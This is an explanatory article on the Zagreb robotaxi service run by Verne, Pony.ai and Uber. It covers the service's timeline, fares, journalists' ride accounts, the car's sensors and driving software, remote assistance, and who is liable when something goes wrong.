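# The robotaxi service in Zagreb, described as Europe's first

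## What is the Zagreb robotaxi service?

Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, has a taxi service whose cars drive themselves. For Euronews' *Look, no hands* (2026), which appeared on 18 October, the reporter Jonathan Benton rode in one with nobody in the driver's seat. Customers who paid for a trip that same week had a trained employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. In early December 2026, rides without that employee were still a test for invited guests.

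Headlines make it easy to confuse the driverless rides with those the public can book. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, correctly reported on 11 September that driverless passenger rides had begun, but a member of the public who then booked a car would still have found somebody in the front seat.

### The terms

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself, with or without a staff member on board. Zagreb has both kinds of ride. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The Zagreb service uses the Arcfox Alpha T5, an electric SUV from the Chinese manufacturer BAIC. In *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, Mrazović (2026) reported for the Croatian news agency Hina that the car must still have a steering wheel and pedals, even when nobody is there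 to use them.

Engineers rate driving systems from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The level depends largely on who has to act when the system cannot handle a situation. Suppose a lorry has shed a tyre on a motorway. A Level 2 system, which many new cars have, can keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time and brake if the system does not react to the tyre. A Level 4 system must deal with the tyre itself and, if it cannot carry on, bring the car to a safe stop without waiting for a human. It does all the driving, but only within set limits, which a Level 5 system would not have.

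Pony.ai, the Chinese company behind the Zagreb system, classes its technology as Level 4 and describes the car's driving computer as an "L4" unit in *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026). The level refers to what the developer designed the system to do, not how well the system does it, and it stays the same when a company puts a person in the car as a precaution. A paid robotaxi in Zagreb therefore looks much like an ordinary car with Level 2 assistance from the outside, because both have somebody sitting behind a steering wheel that turns by itself.

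The safety operator is a trained employee who rides in the robotaxi, watches the road and can take control. The companies prefer the term "AV (autonomous vehicle) operator", and some journalists write "safety driver". A driverless ride is one with no safety operator in the car.

Matanović (2026) reported in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* that the driverless rides in Zagreb run under remote supervision. Verne, the company that operates the cars, told Mrazović that every vehicle has a link to an operations centre for unforeseen situations. Remote assistance is the help that staff in such a centre give to a car or its passengers.

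Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person drives the car from a distance. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) describes two companies that deliver rental cars by remote driving, Elmo of Estonia and Vay, which began in Germany. The customer then gets in and drives the car like any other. These cars are not robotaxis, even though the driver's seat is empty during delivery, because a human is always driving.

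Level 4 limits the system to an operating area, meaning the roads, hours, speeds and weather for which the company intends it. The paid service runs every day in a zone of 90 square kilometres that includes the airport, according to S&P Global's *Pony.ai, Verne and Uber launch commercial robo-taxi service in Zagreb, Croatia*. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that customers can choose any start and destination inside the zone and the system works out the route. Route planning accounts for weather, road conditions and closed streets. Verne currently limits the cars to 80 km/h, although they can reach 130 km/h.

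The driverless rides began on a single 22-kilometre route, which covers much less ground than the zone where customers pick their own addresses. A company can study every junction and pedestrian crossing on a fixed route beforehand and drive through them repeatedly. The zone has far more combinations of streets, turns and stopping places, so good results on the route would not by themselves show that the cars can drive without an operator across the zone.

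### The three companies

Verne, a Croatian company from the Rimac Group, owns the fleet and runs the service. Pony.ai supplies the automated driving system. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, offers the rides in its app, and Verne also offers them in its own. *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (Popa, 2026) describes this division of work, which matches what the companies announced in the spring. Verne also took responsibility for getting regulatory approvals in Europe, according to bne IntelliNews' *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber to launch Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026).

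Riders can book the service through Uber, but Uber neither owns the cars nor built the system that drives them. Euronews introduced the service as Uber's, and people who book through Uber may well see it that way.

### From the announcement to the city's proposal

All the dates below fall in 2026.

- 26 March: Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announced their partnership. Test cars were already on Zagreb's roads, bne IntelliNews reported, and preparations for charging fares had begun.
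- 8 April: Paid rides started. Customers booked them in Verne's app and travelled with a trained operator on board.
- 19 August: Uber began taking bookings for the same cars, its first autonomous rides in Europe. A licensed safety operator sat behind the wheel on each trip.
- 10 September: The first invited passengers rode without an operator, between Verne's headquarters in the Buzin district and Zagreb's airport. Two days later the Slovenian magazine behind Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026) noted that the driver's seat, which an operator had still occupied in August, was now empty.
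- October: Executives and journalists took their turn. Uber's chief executive came away delighted, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Prvi čovjek Ubera oduševljen vožnjom robotaksijem bez vozača u Zagrebu* (2026). Mrazović and a Hina photographer rode to the airport, and their account appeared on 13 October. Vitas (2026), in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača*, showed readers another such ride, and the Euronews report followed on 18 October.
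- Late November: News came out that the city was preparing traffic rules for these cars. National law requires a city to set such rules before it can approve the transport service, as Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!* explained.
- 3 December: Antunović (2026), in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, reported that the city did not propose to confine the cars to particular roads or districts. The change is one of the conditions for commercial rides without an operator, and the proposal gives no date for their start, according to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026).

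In its first months, the service carried paying members of the public, but not everyone who wanted a ride could expect to get one. Pony.ai announced on 8 April, in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), that members of the public could now book and pay. Total Croatia News' *Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb* reported that the rides went to people who had joined the waiting list early, and mostly covered the wider city centre and trips to and from the airport. A month later, The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported ten cars and "a select number of customers". The August opening on Uber probably widened access more than anything before it, because it put the cars in an app that many riders already had. Even then,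 the companies did not disclose the size of the fleet, as Popa noted.

Verne's target date for removing the operators has changed. At the launch, Total Croatia News reported that Verne was aiming for fully driverless operation by the end of 2026, while Tech.eu reported the aim as "as soon as possible", subject to approvals and to the service meeting safety and reliability standards. By October Verne was telling Mrazović that driverless rides should be available to everyone in Zagreb in 2027, with 30 cars. Before then, the company wants to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across the city and offer them first to its own employees. Rides for staff before New Year would arguably meet the original target, although customers would have taken it to mean rides open to the public.

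### Two kinds of ride

The service's published figures come almost entirely from rides with an operator. On 10 September Pony.ai reported that the fleet had covered more than 200,000 kilometres since April, completed several thousand customer rides and earned an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5. Driverless passenger rides only started that day, so those customers had travelled with an operator. By mid-October Verne had counted more than 5,000 rides. That total may include some driverless trips, but probably only a few, because they had been offered for just five weeks, by invitation and on one route.

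Both rides use the same car model, with a driving system from the same maker. The table shows how the rides differed as of early December 2026, except for the size of the paid zone, which dates from the launch.

| | Paid service | Driverless test rides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ride | Customers who book through Verne or, since 19 August, Uber | Passengers with an invitation, among them journalists |
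| Who is in the car | Passengers and a safety operator behind the wheel | Passengers only, with staff supervising remotely |
| Where it runs | Between addresses in a zone of 90 square kilometres, including the airport | On a 22-kilometre route between Buzin and the airport, which Verne plans to extend |
| Is it paid? | Yes | No, these rides are not on sale |

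## What can passengers book, and what happens on a ride?

### Fares, hours and cars

When the paid service opened in April, a ride of any distance cost €1.99, including trips to the airport. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, described the fare as a fraction of what a regular taxi costs. Marko Pejković, Verne's co-founder and chief executive, told AFP that the low price was meant to attract users and encourage feedback. The Star, which carried AFP's story, said prices would probably rise as the service grew.

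According to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, the cars ran every day from 7:00 to 21:00 at launch. In *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*, Juurikas (2026) wrote that rides were also limited to two passengers, with no pets allowed.

The zone covered about 90 square kilometres across the city centre, parts of the south and the area around the airport. Pejković told AFP that Verne would add new areas only after detailed validation. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that the zone had passed 100 square kilometres by September.

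Counts of the cars differ slightly. Juurikas reported nine on launch day, and the Star and Claims Journal reported ten in May. DPA's *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) gave the number as 11 and dated all of them to 8 April, which conflicts with Juurikas's count. By any of these counts, the fleet was tiny for its area of 90 square kilometres. Ten cars would be one for every nine square kilometres, and AFP's reporter noted that people in Zagreb had rarely seen one.

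About 300 people could book rides through Verne's app in May, and another 4,000 were on the waiting list, Pejković told Claims Journal. DPA reported that the service had carried 300 passengers, but that looks like a misunderstanding, since Simmonds (2026), in *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service*, also described the 300 as registered users of the app.

### Booking through Uber

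Uber's customers request an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride, and the app offers them a robotaxi if one is available. The offer includes details of the car and instructions for starting and ending the ride, according to Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*. Customers cannot request a robotaxi specifically, so someone who wants one may get an ordinary driver. Matanović wondered whether people in Zagreb would choose a human driver or the algorithm, which suggests that they can decline the robotaxi.

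At the August launch, Uber's customers could book the cars in "key areas" of Zagreb, including the centre, according to AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026). It is unclear from the phrase "key areas" whether Uber's area matched the whole zone in Verne's own app. The companies promised to widen coverage over time.

The fare on Uber is harder to establish. AsiaOne did not report one. Customers have already requested an UberX or a Comfort when the robotaxi offer appears, so the price may well follow those categories, but this is a guess. In September, Alvarez mentioned €1.99 only as the promotional rate at the start of the service. Verne introduced that rate for rides in its own app months before Uber joined, so it may not apply to rides booked through Uber.

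### Who can ride without an operator

Passengers do not book the driverless rides through the Uber app. On 10 September, Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) reported that the rides were not commercial and that neither Verne's app nor Uber's would offer them in this phase. Matanović reported the same that afternoon. On 11 September, Popa incorrectly wrote that passengers book the rides through Uber.

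The mistake probably comes from the companies' own announcement. *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* refers to invited passengers, but it also says Uber's part in the wider partnership is to give customers access to "the service". A hurried reader could easily take that to include the new test rides. A month later, Vitas, who had just ridden without an operator, explained that cars ordered through either app still came with one.

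Pejković said in early October that hundreds of people would try a driverless ride before the end of the year. He was answering a question from Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, during Khosrowshahi's own ride to the airport, which Poslovni dnevnik covered.

### A paid ride from start to finish

On 30 March, nine days before the service opened to customers, Pejković took what Juurikas calls the first paid ride. Verne released a 20-minute video of it. Pejković ordered the car in Verne's app and it arrived two minutes later, though Juurikas suspected that Verne had placed it nearby for the occasion. The app had matched him with car V45, which had its number on the side and an operator named Dario in the driver's seat.

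The doors stay locked until the customer unlocks them in the app. While the car waits, an external loudspeaker plays a message in Croatian telling customers to unlock the car if it is theirs. A roof display shows "ROBO TAXI" above a message in Croatian thanking people for their patience, presumably meant for drivers stuck behind.

Passengers choose Croatian or English on a touchscreen in the back. According to Simmonds, a recorded voice reminds them to fasten their seat belts, and the car leaves only after they press a button on the screen. In Pejković's video, the screen also showed a cat with a request to start the ride as soon as possible.

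During the ride, the screen shows the street and the vehicles around the car. Passengers can use it to adjust the air conditioning, call Verne's support staff, see how far they have to go or request a stop. These controls matter less while an operator is sitting in front, because a passenger who feels unwell or wants to get out early can tell the operator.

At the end of the ride, the screen switches to the right-hand camera so that passengers can check whether anything is coming before they open the door. They had to get out on that side because the left-hand door, which opens towards the traffic, did not open for passengers at the time. Pejković said in the video that he did not think anyone had fixed it yet.

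### The driverless ride to the airport

Invited passengers board at Verne's headquarters in Buzin, in the south of the city. The companies' announcement describes a route linking the airport with the headquarters and one of the city's main business districts, which English-language reports changed to a "central business district". Poslovni dnevnik places the headquarters inside a business zone, and Matanović identifies that zone as Buzin, so the business district and the starting point are almost certainly the same place. If so, the driverless cars have so far avoided the old centre, where the narrow cobbled streets are among the difficulties of driving in Zagreb that Claims Journal lists.

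The cabin also differs from an ordinary Arcfox's. Alvarez reported that Verne has replaced the front passenger seat with a large display, a touchscreen console, storage space and a place to charge a phone. This leaves more legroom and seats for two. Vitas calls the car a two-seater for this reason, so readers could confuse it with the purpose-built two-seater that Verne is developing.

Mrazović found that the car will not move until every door is shut and the seat belt is fastened. The large display then shows the whole route and offers entertainment. Pejković said in the March video that staff in the operations centre could give a hesitating car instructions, such as permission to pass an obstacle, but could not take over the driving.

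Because of Verne's 80 km/h limit, the car avoids the bypass and takes the road towards Velika Gorica, the town next to the airport, then approaches the airport through the area around the old terminal building, as Vitas reported. Pavić (2026), in *Iskušali smo robotaksi*, put the trip at about 17 minutes. Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026) carried almost the same text four days earlier, so the two articles describe the same ride.

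Poslovni dnevnik gives the route's total length as 22 kilometres. A car that covered that distance in the 17 minutes would have averaged about 78 km/h, which is hardly possible with traffic lights and a limit of 80 km/h. The figure probably counts both directions or includes stretches of road that a single trip does not use. If so, a passenger going one way would travel well under 22 kilometres without an operator.

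The ride quickly stopped feeling strange to Pavić, who relaxed more as it went on. It soon seemed obvious that the car did not need a human. It rained on the day of Vitas's ride, and he was glad to see how the car handled wet roads. He judged its driving flawless.

### Braking, slowdowns and takeovers

The clearest driving fault in any of these accounts appears in Verne's own video of Pejković's ride, when the car slowed to 40 km/h where it should have slowed only to 70. The operator said "Reported," and Pejković told viewers that Verne had to fix things like this, which took a very long time. Nobody was hurt or much inconvenienced, but a car that slows to 40 for no visible reason on a fast road can surprise the driver behind it, and passengers on the airport route have no operator to notice and report it.

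During an AFP reporter's ride in early May, an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane and the robotaxi stopped suddenly. A calm recorded voice then apologised for the braking. The system seems to have reacted as a careful human driver would have. The operator on the ride, Verne employee Deni Link, did not have to step in at any point, according to The Star.

The reporter whose story appeared in Claims Journal also rode with an operator that spring. The car overtook slow traffic and steered smoothly around a manhole. DPA's article from the same week reports what Verne told the agency about the fleet, the price and the plans, but doesn't describe a test ride.

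None of these accounts describes an operator taking control. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told AFP that "most" rides finished without any intervention, which suggests that operators did step in on some, but he gave no figure. That number would be more useful than any single journalist's account, because each intervention means a trained person thought the car needed help.

In October the journalists rode without an operator, so nobody on board could have taken over in the usual way. Mrazović saw the car obey signs and lights, stop for pedestrian crossings and handle junctions without braking suddenly. Khosrowshahi called his ride safe and reliable. tportal's *Isprobali smo Verneov robotaksi* (2026) describes a test in which a cyclist suddenly appeared, so not all the October rides were uneventful. Euronews sent its reporter the same month.

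The accounts from October are calmer than those from the spring, although the cars had no human backup in the front seat. This doesn't show that the system improved over those six months, because AFP's car drove through downtown Zagreb, while the driverless cars ran between an office on the southern side of the city and an airport outside it. Pejković did say in the March video that the system had come a long way in its first four or five months of testing in Zagreb.

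Verne was also involved in nearly all the rides. Cindrić sat in the car with AFP's reporter. A photographer documented another press trip on 13 May, from Verne's headquarters to the Arena Zagreb sports hall and back, according to a caption in Glas Slavonije's *Zagreb postao prvi europski grad u kojem korisnici preko Uberove aplikacije mogu* (2026). Mrazović called Hina's October trip a "demonstration", in quotation marks, and tportal said Verne had made its ride possible. Khosrowshahi rode with Pejković beside him, and the company he runs has invested in Verne, so he had an incentive to view the ride favourably.

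The reporters' observations may still be accurate. AFP reported the sudden stop even though a Verne manager was in the car, and Verne left the needless slowdown in its own video. But a company that invites the press will naturally choose a route it trusts, and a few trips of about 15 minutes each are unlikely to include the rare situations in which a driving system fails.

Paying customers have taken far more rides than journalists, and they chose their own destinations. Most of what is known about their opinions comes from Verne. Simmonds reported in May that passengers were praising the service highly, based on Verne's figure that around 90% of them had given it four or five stars. Those passengers had joined the waiting list early because they wanted to ride in a robotaxi, and they paid €1.99 for a ride. Customers who request an ordinary car on Uber and get a robotaxi, perhaps at an ordinary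 price, may be harder to please.

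## How does the car drive with nobody at the wheel?

The car carries everything it needs to steer, brake and accelerate: sensors, a detailed map and a computer that runs the driving software. Remote staff can only give the car advice.

Pony.ai markets its hardware and software together as the "Virtual Driver". The cars in Zagreb have the seventh generation, which Pony.ai launched in April 2025 on three models, including the Arcfox Alpha T5. The fullest description is in Pony.ai's annual report for 2025, on the Hong Kong stock exchange's site HKEXnews. The report covers the seventh generation as a whole and gives far more detail on the design than on the results.

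### The sensors

The annual report lists these sensors on each car:

| Sensor | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 9 | Distances and shapes in three dimensions, by day or night |
| Camera | 14 | Colour and fine detail, such as signs, lane markings and traffic lights |
| Radar | 4 | Distance and speed of objects, even in rain, snow and fog |
| Microphone | 4 | Sounds, probably including sirens |
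| Water sensor | 2 | Water the car is driving through |
| Collision sensor suite | 1 | Contact with another object |

That makes 34 sensors of six kinds. Gasgoo (2025) reported the same total for the Arcfox version, so the general figures should hold for the model in Zagreb.

A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Light takes about 0.4 microseconds to reach a tram 60 metres away and come back, and many such measurements together produce a three-dimensional picture of the street. Lidar works in the dark but cannot distinguish a red light from a green one, so the system also needs cameras. Low sun can dazzle a camera, and thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Radar works better in fog but shows an object's shape only coarsely. Pony.ai therefore overlaps the sensors' fields of view, and it has developed a cleaning system for them because mud can block a camera's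 view.

According to the annual report, the sensors can detect things up to 650 metres away, and the radars alone reach 300 metres. At Verne's limit of 80 km/h, the car would take 29 seconds to cover 650 metres, and it needs only about 50 metres to stop on a dry road. The long range is much more useful on the open road to the airport than in the city centre, where a parked van can hide a child five metres away.

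### The computer and its backups

The driving computer uses Nvidia's Drive Orin, a processor for self-driving cars. ChinaEV Home's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025) puts its capacity at 1,016 TOPS, or about a thousand trillion simple operations per second. This figure doesn't measure how well the software drives.

If a part fails on an ordinary car, the driver can usually react, for example by pulling harder on the wheel when the power steering stops working. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so it needs a second way to carry out each critical task. Pony.ai calls this redundancy.

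Several processors in the computer check one another's work and can take over for one another. Some programs that normally run on the graphics processor can move to the main processor after an error. If the main power supply fails, a backup keeps the computer running.

The backups for brakes and steering are harder to assess. The annual report states that the car has redundant actuators, the parts that turn the computer's commands into movement, such as the steering motor. It doesn't itemise them, so it's unclear whether the second braking system can stop the car as quickly as the first. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Gen-7 Robotaxi fleet goes into operation in Guangzhou, Shenzhen* reports more than 20 redundancy mechanisms and 1,000 items that the car monitors for safety. A list of the failures they cover would be more informative than these totals.

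*Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong* describes the seventh-generation robotaxi as the company's first to use only automotive-grade components, which have to withstand years of heat, damp and vibration in a car.

### One left turn, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn left off a street in Zagreb. It has to cross two tram tracks in the middle of the street, a lane of oncoming traffic, and then a pedestrian crossing over the side street. An oncoming tram is 70 metres away, and somebody looking at a phone is standing at the kerb by the crossing. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the steps follow Pony.ai's description of its software.

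The system must locate the car precisely, because an error of one metre could put a waiting car in the path of a tram. Satellite navigation gives a position, but tall buildings can block or reflect the signal. An inertial measurement unit records how the car accelerates and turns, which helps to bridge short gaps in the signal. The software combines both with a high-definition map, much more detailed than the one on a phone. Systems of this kind usually also match kerbs and poles in the lidar picture to the same objects on the map.

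The next step is detection, which Pony.ai calls perception. The software combines the sensor data, picks out the tram and the pedestrian, and estimates the position and speed of each. It then tracks them from one moment to the next using a version of the extended Kalman filter. This method predicts where an object should be, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and calculates a value between the two, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the filter predicts that the tram is at 69 metres and a noisy measurement puts it at 65, the estimate will stay close to 69.

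Pony.ai adds some fixed rules to what the software has learned from data. One is that a pedestrian rarely moves faster than 10 metres per second. If a measurement shows the person at the kerb moving at 15 metres per second, it is probably wrong.

The third step is to predict what other road users will do. For each one, the software calculates several possible paths and gives each path a probability. The tram is easy to predict because it can't leave its rails. At 10 metres per second, it will reach the turning point in seven seconds. The pedestrian is harder, and the software might give an 80% chance that the person stays at the kerb and a 20% chance that they step out.

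Now the system has to choose a path. The car could cross the tracks and reach the pedestrian crossing in four seconds, well ahead of the tram. But the crossing starts only four metres beyond the tracks, less than the length of the car. If the pedestrian steps out, the car will have to stop with its rear over the rails, three seconds before the tram gets there. Waiting would delay the car by perhaps ten seconds.

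According to the annual report, Pony.ai's planner looks for the best decision under each prediction and also prepares for the worst case, so in this example the car should wait. If the software planned only for the most likely case, the car would go. The planner also uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. For example, if the car creeps forward, the pedestrian may stay put or an oncoming driver may slow down. Pony.ai credits game theory with a roughly tenfold improvement in safety on congested roads but gives no data to support this.

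Finally, the control software turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The whole process repeats many times a second. If the tram stops early or the pedestrian walks away, the car can change its plan in the next round. AFP's reporter felt such a change in May, when the robotaxi braked for a vehicle that had veered into the wrong lane.

The five steps are less distinct in the actual software. Pony.ai now uses end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns much of the process of turning sensor data into driving decisions as one task. This avoids losing information between separate programs but can make mistakes harder to trace. Pony.ai has kept features of the separate steps and trained another model to explain what the network has detected and decided.

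### Training in simulation

One way to train a driving system is to have it copy recordings of human drivers. This works well for ordinary traffic, but the recordings contain few near-crashes, so the system has little to copy when it most needs to react well.

Pony.ai relies more on reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives a score for the results. In the left turn, it would lose a great many points for a collision, fewer for stopping on the tracks, and only a few for each second of delay. After many attempts, the software becomes more likely to choose actions that score well.

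The scoring is difficult to get right. If the penalty for delay is too small, the car may never turn, and if it is too large, the car will push into gaps that are too small. Pony.ai has people rate the system's driving for safety, comfort and efficiency, then uses their ratings to train a program that can score far more situations than people could.

Pony.ai trains the driving software in PonyWorld, a simulator it has developed since 2020. PonyWorld generates streets, weather and sensor data, along with other road users who respond to the simulated car, because people may behave differently around a robotaxi than around a human driver. It can also simulate events that would be too dangerous to stage on a real street. Pony.ai's examples include a child running out, debris falling from a lorry and an uncovered manhole. The car that carried Claims Journal's reporter in Zagreb steered smoothly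 around a manhole, but that doesn't show whether the software learned to do so in the simulator.

Pony.ai estimates that PonyWorld could produce more than ten billion miles of simulated driving a week. Over a year, that would be more than 800 billion kilometres, compared with the several million that the company could previously collect on real roads. The comparison overstates the simulator's advantage, because simulated driving is only useful if the people and vehicles in it behave realistically. If simulated pedestrians always looked before crossing, for example, no amount of simulated driving would prepare the software for someone who crosses while looking at a phone.

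*Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving* (2026), published two days after paid rides started in Zagreb, describes a newer version that addresses part of this problem. The driving software records the intention behind each decision, and the system compares it with what happened. The system then flags the types of situation where the results were poor so that human teams can collect more real examples of them. Pony.ai uses these examples to correct the simulator and retrain the software.

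Every update also carries a risk, since a change that helps the car drive better around trams could make it drive worse around cyclists. Pony.ai checks for such setbacks with simulations and road tests. It has not shown how well these tests predict performance in a city new to the system.

### Preparing the system for Zagreb

Cindrić told Mrazović that the companies had calibrated the system for Zagreb's traffic by mapping the city and collecting data. He said the system included "absolutely every" sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle lane and tram line.

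With such a map, the system can account for a crossing before the sensors detect it, for instance when a tram blocks the view. But the map can be out of date. If workers move a crossing 20 metres during roadworks, the system has to rely on its sensors rather than the map, and the companies then have to correct the map. Pony.ai expects end-to-end learning to reduce its dependence on maps in new cities, but judging by Cindrić's account, Zagreb has not benefited much from that yet.

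In the video that Juurikas described, Pejković explained that the companies also had to rework parts of the system for European traffic rules. For example, cars in China and the United States can often turn right at a red light, but in Zagreb they may not. A system that still followed the Chinese rule would turn right through a red light while a pedestrian had a green one.

According to the annual report, Pony.ai now needs about half a month to enter a new city, down from six months. Zagreb took much longer. By Pejković's account, testing had been going on for four or five months when he took the first paid ride in March. Driverless passenger rides were still more than five months away. The half-month figure probably covers getting the software to work on new streets, but not the testing a company does before it removes the operator.

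Some of the improvement comes from daily driving. Pony.ai's software searches the cars' recordings for unusual situations and adds them to the training data. Operators also report faults. However, Pony.ai stores each market's data locally and separately, so it is unclear how much of the data recorded in Zagreb is used in the company's central training.

### When something breaks

Pony.ai's system has three modes. In normal mode, the car drives as described above while software checks for faults. If the software finds one, the car switches to a degraded mode, in which it can still drive to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, the car enters a "minimal risk condition", in which it should at least stop in its lane without hitting anything.

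Both emergency modes run on separate hardware, with their own sensors and computing, because a fault that disabled the main system could otherwise disable them too. In *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, the companies describe the car as having "fail-operational capabilities", which means it can keep working after a failure instead of switching off.

On the road to the airport, a car that loses one camera may be able to continue to a lay-by. After a more serious failure, it might have to stop where it is, with traffic approaching from behind at 80 km/h. In the city centre, a car that stops in its lane could block trams, which can't go around it. "Minimal risk" is therefore relative, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, but less so than driving on with a system that no longer works.

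These modes depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. In Pejković's video, the car slowed down needlessly even though nothing seems to have broken. The software made a poor decision and the car carried it out. On a driverless ride, the car has to avoid or correct such a mistake itself, because it travels 22 metres every second at 80 km/h and a remote employee would often notice too late.

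### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance is for less urgent problems. For example, a delivery van may have stopped in a narrow street where the only way past is over a solid line. The sensors and computer are working, but the system cannot tell whether to wait or pass. A driverless car can then contact the operations centre, where an employee looks at the situation and selects an answer, such as permission to pass.

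The driving system still has to find a path around the van, watch for oncoming traffic and brake if a cyclist appears. The annual report describes the same division of work across Pony.ai's fleets. Staff can suggest a new route or tell a car to pull over, but Pony.ai expects them to step in only in unusual cases, such as temporary road closures or severe congestion.

Juurikas compared this approach with those of two American companies. Waymo's remote staff also advise the car without taking over, whereas Tesla has confirmed that its staff can drive a car remotely at low speed. Remote driving could free a stuck car, but it needs a fast and dependable connection. Pony.ai argues that leaving out remote driving also gives hackers fewer opportunities. Without it, though, somebody may have to go and fetch the car if the system cannot follow the advice.

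The number of driverless cars that each of Verne's remote staff watches is not public. Pony.ai's annual report mentions workstations with several screens where one person can oversee a group of cars, but gives no number. Verne has so few driverless cars on its single route that it could easily assign one employee to each, and it may well do so at this stage.

Pony.ai's Wang Haojun, in remarks carried by Longport, named the ratio of remote assistance as one of the main things to look at once a Level 4 service operates on a large scale. He considered the distance between human interventions, a common measure for cars with drivers, irrelevant at that stage. That makes sense for a fleet with no drivers, but the paid cars in Zagreb still have operators, so both measures would be useful there.

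The car's mobile connection to the operations centre can fail. Pejković said in the March video that the car can drive without the internet. It would still stop for a pedestrian, because the sensors and computer that make it brake are on board. But it couldn't get advice from the centre, and its passengers might be unable to reach Verne's support staff through the screen. It is unclear whether the car would finish the trip or pull over. If it met the delivery van during the outage, it would presumably have to wait until the van moved or the connection came back.

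### Where and when the system can drive

The companies aim to extend the driverless rides from the airport route to the whole zone of the paid service. The city has proposed setting no limits on streets or districts. If it adopts that proposal, the size of the operating area will depend more on what the companies have mapped and tested.

Verne limits the car to 80 km/h, although its top speed is 130 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the car would need about 2.6 times as much road to brake from 130 km/h as from 80. The lower speed also gives the system more time to detect an obstacle and makes a mistake less severe.

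The paid service started with hours of 7:00 to 21:00, more likely because operators and support staff have to be on duty than because of darkness. In December the sun sets in Zagreb soon after 16:00, so a car on this timetable drives in the dark for almost five hours every evening.

The car can plan a route around a closed road if somebody has entered the closure into the data. If the police close a street after an accident, the first robotaxi to arrive may have to detect the cones and find another way, or contact the operations centre for help.

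Weather is the least clear of the limits, and the driverless rides are now going into their first winter. Pony.ai designed the seventh generation to work in rain, snow and fog, and Vitas's driverless ride took place in the rain, but it is still unclear how much snow would stop the service in Zagreb. Snow can cover lane markings and stick to sensors, and it lengthens braking distances. The map can help when markings are hidden, and the cleaning system can help clear the sensors, but the car still has to slow down on slippery roads.

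## Who runs the service, who paid for it, and why is the technology Chinese?

Verne owns and runs the fleet and employs the operators who ride in the cars. It works with European regulators on both Zagreb and the cities the partners want to enter later, according to EVWire.

In March, TNW (2026) listed both the driving system and the car as Pony.ai's contribution, because Pony.ai developed the robotaxi version of the Arcfox with BAIC. Uber brings the customers through its app, which bne IntelliNews says works in over 70 countries.

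Uber has also invested in Verne. In March it said only that it intended to invest. On the day of the launch, TNW (2026) wrote that Uber was investing, and in an October interview with Mrazović, Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, counted it among the existing investors. The size of the investment is unclear.

### Who answers to the passenger?

Croatian law generally makes the owner of a moving car liable for harm the car causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Verne owns the robotaxis, so it would generally be liable if a passenger who booked through Uber were hurt when the car braked hard. EU rules also require cars to carry insurance that covers injuries to passengers. The passenger should therefore not have to find out whether Pony.ai's software or BAIC's brakes were at fault. Verne or its insurer could take that up with the suppliers afterwards.

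How much Verne could recover from the makers depends partly on contracts that are not public. Verne might also bear some of the makers' liability, because EU product liability law can treat a company that imports a product as if it had made it. That would depend on who imported the Arcfoxes from China. New EU rules that count software as a product in its own right should make it easier to claim directly against a software supplier, but they cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so they exclude the cars already in Zagreb.

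For a wrong fare or a car that never arrives, the customer would presumably complain to whichever app took the booking.

It is also unclear how the companies share the fares. Uber normally keeps part of each fare and passes on the rest. Pony.ai could charge Verne for each car, for each kilometre or for a share of the takings. Fares have brought in very little so far, about €10,000 if all of the roughly 5,000 rides up to mid-October cost the introductory €1.99. Almost all the money has come from investors and, for a different car, from Croatian taxpayers and the EU.

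### From Project 3 Mobility to Verne

Mate Rimac became known for electric sports cars, and his group now also makes battery systems for other carmakers. The robotaxi company started in 2019 as Project 3 Mobility, with Rimac and Pejković among its founders. The old name still appears in reports about the company's public grant, and EVWire spotted it on the side of a test car in a photograph from March 2026.

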